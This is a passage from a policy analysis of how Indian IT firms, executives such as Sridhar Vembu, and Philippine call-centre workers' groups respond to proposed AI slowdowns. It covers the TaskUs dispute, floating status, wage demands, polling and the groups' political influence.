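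By June, the association put the sector's revenue from AI services at $10–12 billion, according to IANS's *AI to expand, not reduce role of India's IT services sector* (2026). This is only 3–4% of the industry's total revenue, but it is the part its members most want investors to notice. An association that tells clients and shareholders AI is an opportunity would find it awkward to support a slowdown on the grounds that AI is destroying its members' business.

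These companies would find safety rules easier to support, because they could sell the monitoring and audit work that Kotak expects, whether or not frontier training slowed.

### Sridhar Vembu's case against a pause

In Business Standard's *AI doom fears overstated, global pause unrealistic*, an interview from 23 September, Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, accuses the American AI developers of wanting everyone else to slow down so that they can dominate the market. He thinks a laboratory that is worried about AI should slow down by itself. Vembu does not speak for the outsourcing firms, because Zoho sells its own business software instead of its engineers' time.

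But Vembu also says in the interview that laboratories have little incentive to stop while their competitors continue. Amodei gave the same reason for wanting coordination. It is therefore unfair to treat a company's reluctance to stop unilaterally as proof that its concern is insincere.

Vembu has a better point about the AI companies' behaviour. In NDTV Profit's *'Can Slow Down Themselves'*, he compares them to good students who tell the rest of the class not to study while secretly studying, and notes that they kept launching models after calling for a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. Its later decision to delay training by about six weeks answers part of this criticism.

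Vembu worries about the number of software jobs, although he expects other kinds of work to expand. He is considering barring junior engineers at Zoho from using AI until they have mastered the basics. He cites a study of junior lawyers who finished tasks faster with AI but did not necessarily learn how to do them without it. Zoho can probably afford such a rule because no client pays it by the hour. An outsourcing firm that adopted it could lose bids to a rival whose juniors used AI from their first day.

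Other executives have questioned whether a slowdown is realistic or sincere. Pankit Desai, who runs the Indian cybersecurity firm Sequretek, doubts that developers will stop, because they now need money for infrastructure more than people to improve AI. He also says distrust between countries makes a global agreement unlikely (Das, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*).

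Rohit Tandon, who leads an AI practice at Deloitte in the United States, suspects that American developers want safety rules partly to protect themselves from open-weight models. In Business Standard's *India's IT giants face identity crisis as AI disrupts traditional biz model* (2026), he warns that excessive rules could push much of the world towards those models. If he is right about the motive, Indian suppliers have a reason to be wary of such rules, because cheap open-weight models let them cut costs without paying an American developer. But the same models also help clients demand lower prices.

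### The TaskUs dispute and the threatened stoppage

In November 2026, BPO Employees Solidarity, a group of Philippine workers, threatened a national work stoppage, the "National Day to Disconnect", if the government did not respond to the threat from AI. The group planned to discuss the idea at its first general assembly, where it expected more than 100 workers from various call centres, according to the Daily Tribune.

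The immediate cause was a restructuring at TaskUs, an American outsourcing company with many employees in the Philippines. Client accounts closed, and the changes reportedly affected more than 1,000 permanent employees. BES alleges that workers faced forced transfers, demotions and pay cuts. It presents the dispute as an example of AI-driven downsizing, but a client may also close an account because it has found a cheaper supplier or has fewer customers to serve. The published allegations do not establish why the TaskUs accounts closed.

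BES also fears that TaskUs could abuse "floating status", in which an employee keeps the job but has no work and receives no pay. In a similar dispute in Cebu in late 2025, a multinational planned to put more than 400 people on floating status for up to six months. The BPO Industry Employees' Network (BIEN), a longer-established workers' group, warned that many would resign before the six months were over and that the company would then avoid paying them severance (Cebu Daily News' *BPO workers join Bonifacio Day protest in Cebu, demand labor protections* (2025)). Floating status could also hide the effect of AI on jobs, because layoff counts do not include workers who resign.

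BES wants the government to guarantee consultation with workers, fair redeployment, retraining, help finding new jobs, and income protection for those who lose work. It also objects to the digital economy agreement that Southeast Asian ministers signed in November, saying the agreement promotes digital trade without enforceable protection against displacement by AI, overwork or surveillance by algorithms.

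BES wants foreign clients to share legal liability when an outsourcing company violates workers' rights. If an American bank's supplier withheld pay from its agents in Manila, the agents could claim the money from the bank. This would give the bank a reason to check how the supplier treated workers when introducing AI. However, a Philippine worker might struggle to enforce a claim against a company with no assets in the region.

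### What other workers' groups want

BIEN objects to how companies deploy AI, not to AI itself, according to Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry*. AI tools now monitor agents' tone, pitch and choice of words, and companies give agents 170 seconds for tasks that used to be allowed 200. This 15% cut is close to the 13% saving in labour that support agents achieved with a GPT-3 assistant, so a pause in training would do little to reverse it.

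In July 2026, BIEN's Cebu branch called on Congress to pass the long-delayed Magna Carta for BPO Workers bill and to set a minimum entry-level wage of ₱36,000 a month. It also asked President Marcos to deal with AI-related layoffs and unpaid floating status, according to SunStar's *Cebu labor groups launch ‘People’s Sona’* (2026).

The demand for higher wages could conflict with the wish to keep jobs, because higher wages would give employers more reason to automate. An AI tool that saves 15% of an agent's time is worth about ₱3,000 a month to an employer that pays the agent ₱20,000, and ₱5,400 to one that pays ₱36,000. Agents would still be better off with the higher wage for as long as they kept their jobs.

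Indian IT unions have also focused on dismissals. After TCS announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs in 2025, the Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate, a workers' group based in Pune, asked the labour ministry to intervene. A union in Karnataka, the state that includes Bengaluru, complained to the state's labour department. Both wanted the authorities to apply existing labour law to the company.

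Workers who help build AI may have different interests from those it replaces. Innodata, an American company that labels data and tests AI models, reportedly dismissed about 550 people in India on 26 October 2026 and cut jobs in the Philippines. NDTV's *US AI Company Innodata Cuts Nearly 550 Jobs In India* (2026) reports that the numbers come from employees and social media and that the company has not confirmed them. Termination letters mentioned a fall in assignments. A pause could further reduce demand for training data, so a data labeller in Manila might oppose a measure that would help a call-centre agent in the same city.

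### Which demands would limit AI

The table sorts the main demands by whether they would limit frontier training, limit deployment or help displaced workers. Some general labour demands fit none of these.

| Who | Demand or policy | Type |
|---|---|---|
| BES | Protection against displacement by AI | Deployment limit if it restricts replacing staff, otherwise help for workers |
| BES | Protection from surveillance by algorithms | Deployment limit |
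| BES | Retraining, redeployment, job placement and income protection | Help for displaced workers |
| BES | Shared liability for foreign clients | General labour protection |
| BIEN in Cebu | Action on AI layoffs and unpaid floating status | Mainly help for displaced workers |
| BIEN in Cebu | A ₱36,000 entry-level wage | General labour protection |
| Indian IT unions | Enforcement of labour law over the TCS job cuts | General labour protection |
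| IBPAP | Voluntary rules on the use of AI | Voluntary deployment limit, with some help for workers |
| Vembu | No AI for junior engineers until they learn the basics | Deployment limit within one company |

None of these demands would stop anyone from training a more capable model. That is sensible for the workers at least, because someone on floating status needs an income now, and she lost her work to a tool that already exists or a decision the client has already made. A pause would mainly help people who still have jobs and might lose them to a later model.

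Helping displaced workers also avoids the main problem with limiting deployment in one country, that clients can move the work elsewhere. Tax-funded income support does not raise a supplier's price, so it would give clients no reason to leave. Paying 1,000 floating employees ₱18,000 a month, half the wage BIEN wants, for six months would cost ₱108 million, about as much as the little over ₱100 million IBPAP has secured for training across the whole industry.

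### Public opinion

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed people in 25 countries about AI. In India, where it interviewed people face to face, 89% had at least some trust in their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively, the highest share in any of the countries. The survey did not include the Philippines.

This does not mean that Indians want slower AI, because a person who trusts the government to regulate AI could equally accept its decision in September not to pause research. The question also leaves "regulate" undefined, so some respondents might have been thinking of fake videos and others of lost jobs. A survey to measure support for a pause would have to specify that existing AI tools would stay available, and include separate questions about restricting those tools and about helping people who lose work.

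Face-to-face interviews matter in a country like India because online panels over-represent city residents and people with more education. If 60% of city residents and 30% of rural residents supported a slowdown, a panel with 90% of its members from cities would show 57% support. The true figure would be 40% in a country where a third of people live in cities. Weighting the answers can correct part of this error, but rural people who join online panels may hold different views from neighbours who have never used a chatbot.

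The same bias makes panels more useful for studying the people whose jobs are at stake. Graduates in large cities are the people who work for exporters or hope to, so an online survey might measure their views fairly well, even if it revealed little about farmers' views.

Workers who worry that AI will take their jobs do not always support limits on it. A trainer in the Philippine outsourcing industry told Davao Today that she was partly afraid AI would take over, and she responded by teaching herself Excel formulas. This is only one interview, but her response would make sense for many workers, because she can learn Excel this month and her support for a pause would have almost no effect on whether one happened.

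### Who could change national policy

The companies have more influence than the workers. IBPAP already runs training with government agencies, and it can tell ministers how much revenue and how many jobs depend on a decision. BES expected about one in every 19,000 of the industry's workers to attend its first assembly. Attendance is not the same as membership, and support could grow quickly after large layoffs, but BES is still far from being able to stop the industry's work for a day.

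A small strike could still embarrass an individual company, because its client would notice unanswered calls within minutes. In response, the client could send the calls to another country or decide to automate them sooner. This makes a strike riskier for call-centre workers than for jeepney drivers, whose passengers cannot be served from abroad.

Workers' groups have tried to gain strength by joining other campaigns. In March 2026, BIEN urged call-centre workers to support a national transport strike over fuel prices, arguing that they too depended on the drivers to get to work (Daily Tribune's *BPO workers urged to join transport strike* (2026)). Its Cebu branch had marched in an anti-corruption rally in November 2025. Such alliances bring larger crowds, but they divide attention between AI and wages, fuel and corruption.

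Workers can also lose their jobs for organising. Ecaldre (2026), in *BPO worker’s dismissal as retaliation for labor organizing*, argues that a company dismissed Kyle Enero, the president of BIEN in Cebu, because of his union work. Even if the company had another reason, colleagues who believe Ecaldre's account may decide not to join BIEN.

The industry's past successes show how differently governments treat the two sides. In 2022 the Philippine government required many outsourcing firms to bring staff back to the office or lose tax breaks. After the industry objected, the government let the firms register with a different investment agency and keep both remote work and the tax breaks. In July 2024, Nasscom and technology companies objected to a bill in the Indian state of Karnataka that would have reserved private-sector jobs for local people, and the state suspended it within days.

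Workers have had more success getting officials to enforce existing rules than getting new ones passed. After an earthquake in September 2025, BIEN in Cebu asked the labour department to investigate companies that had reportedly forced people straight back to work. According to a Cebu Daily News headline, the department's regional office ordered one outsourcing firm to stop operating until it corrected violations, though the complaint may not have been the reason. The Magna Carta, which would create new rights, was still before Congress when BIEN renewed its demand for it in July 2026.

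These workers could also seek help through the new Philippine AI council. Its task is to recommend protections against automation, which could include income support or limits on floating status.
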